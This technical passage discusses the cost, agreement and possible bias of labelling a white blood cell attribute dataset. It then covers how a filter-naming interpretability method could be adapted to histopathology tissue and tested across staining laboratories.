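Tsutsui and colleagues describe in unusual detail the work of labelling their white blood cell dataset, which has 113,278 attribute labels. They paid biomedical students an average of 0.17 Singapore dollars per image to label the attributes, and 0.20 per image to correct the outlines. Two research scientists drew the first 2,000 outline maps with the help of software. A network trained on these maps drew the rest, which the students corrected.

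| Task | Images | Payment per image (S$) | Total (S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling 11 attributes | 10,298 | 0.17 | 1,751 |
| Correcting outlines | 8,298 | 0.20 | 1,660 |

The total of about S$3,400 is low because it leaves out the most expensive staff, who were the research scientists who reviewed every image and three pathologists, each with more than ten years of experience, who helped define the attributes and settle doubtful cases. The students also needed training, a trial on 100 images and feedback on their first 200.

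When other annotators repeated the process on 1,000 images, 96.1% of their attribute labels matched the originals. After correcting for chance, agreement was lowest for cell size, because it is often hard to tell whether a cell is more than twice as wide as a red blood cell.

The students knew each cell's type while labelling it. Tsutsui and colleagues call this a compromise, because hiring pathologists for the whole task would have cost too much. Knowing the type probably reduced careless mistakes, but it may also have led students to record what a neutrophil normally looks like instead of what they saw. High agreement doesn't rule this out, because a second group with the same information could make the same mistake. This possible bias also makes the strong correlation between attributes and cell types weaker evidence that the labels are right.

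Tissue takes longer to annotate because it contains so many objects. At the five seconds per mark assumed earlier for bird landmarks, a pathologist would need about 32 hours to mark the 23,237 cells in the liver vessels. Naming filters would take less time. If two pathologists each spent two minutes on each of the 256 filters in a layer like that of Hsu and colleagues, they would need about 17 hours altogether, and the names they disagreed on would be less trustworthy.

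### What to change before using the method

The requirement that each filter have a single activation peak has to be dropped first. The simplest way is to remove the mask and use each filter's average activation, as Hsu and colleagues did. This keeps information about quantity and lets a filter respond to collagen or another texture. If the filters then respond to too many different things to be named, the loss function from Shen and colleagues might help, since it trains groups of filters to agree on regions of any shape.

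Giving the mask several peaks wouldn't work at the usual resolution. A 14×14 map has fewer than five positions for each of 40 nuclei. Forty diamonds of 25 positions each would cover the map several times over, so the mask would delete almost nothing. Even if each diamond contained only the peak and its four neighbours, 40 of them could cover the whole map. A network would need a much finer map to separate the nuclei.

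Another option is to find the cells first and cut out a small image of each one. The original method could then treat each cell as a single object and add up the contributions of all the cells. This would suit a diagnosis that depends on abnormal cells, but it would miss the structure of glands and other tissue. A second set of filters could detect that structure in the whole patch, and the explanation could list its contribution separately.

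The names given to filters should describe tissue types or cell attributes, such as "collagen" or "lobed nucleus", and should include "mixed" and "unrecognised". Researchers should also check each name on slides from patients whose images were not used in training or naming. Even thousands of patches from one patient are not enough for this check, because they share the same tumour, stain and scanner.

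A cell classifier can perform much worse on slides from another laboratory. When Tsutsui and colleagues tested one on two outside datasets, its F1 score fell from 99.7% to 56.4% on one and 74.2% on the other. Differences in staining are one likely reason. They defined their attributes for a particular stain, and on differently stained images of cells from Covid-19 patients, the network sometimes predicted the wrong colour for the cytoplasm. It recognised vacuoles correctly in most cases, so names based on shape may transfer better than names based on colour.

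Attributes can also show where a classifier fails. Tsutsui and colleagues examined a network that detects a rare leukaemia and found that it missed 78% of the cancerous cells with blue cytoplasm, compared with 57% of the others. The training data contained few cancerous cells with blue cytoplasm. The attribute network predicted these colours for a type of cell it had not been trained on, so a person should check a sample of the predictions before anyone acts on the result.

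To test a tissue filter, two laboratories could stain neighbouring sections of the same sample. Suppose a pathologist counts about the same number of lymphocytes in both, but the "lymphocyte" filter has an average activation of 0.20 in one section and 0.05 in the other. The filter then depends on the stain as well as the cells, and its contribution would differ fourfold between the laboratories.
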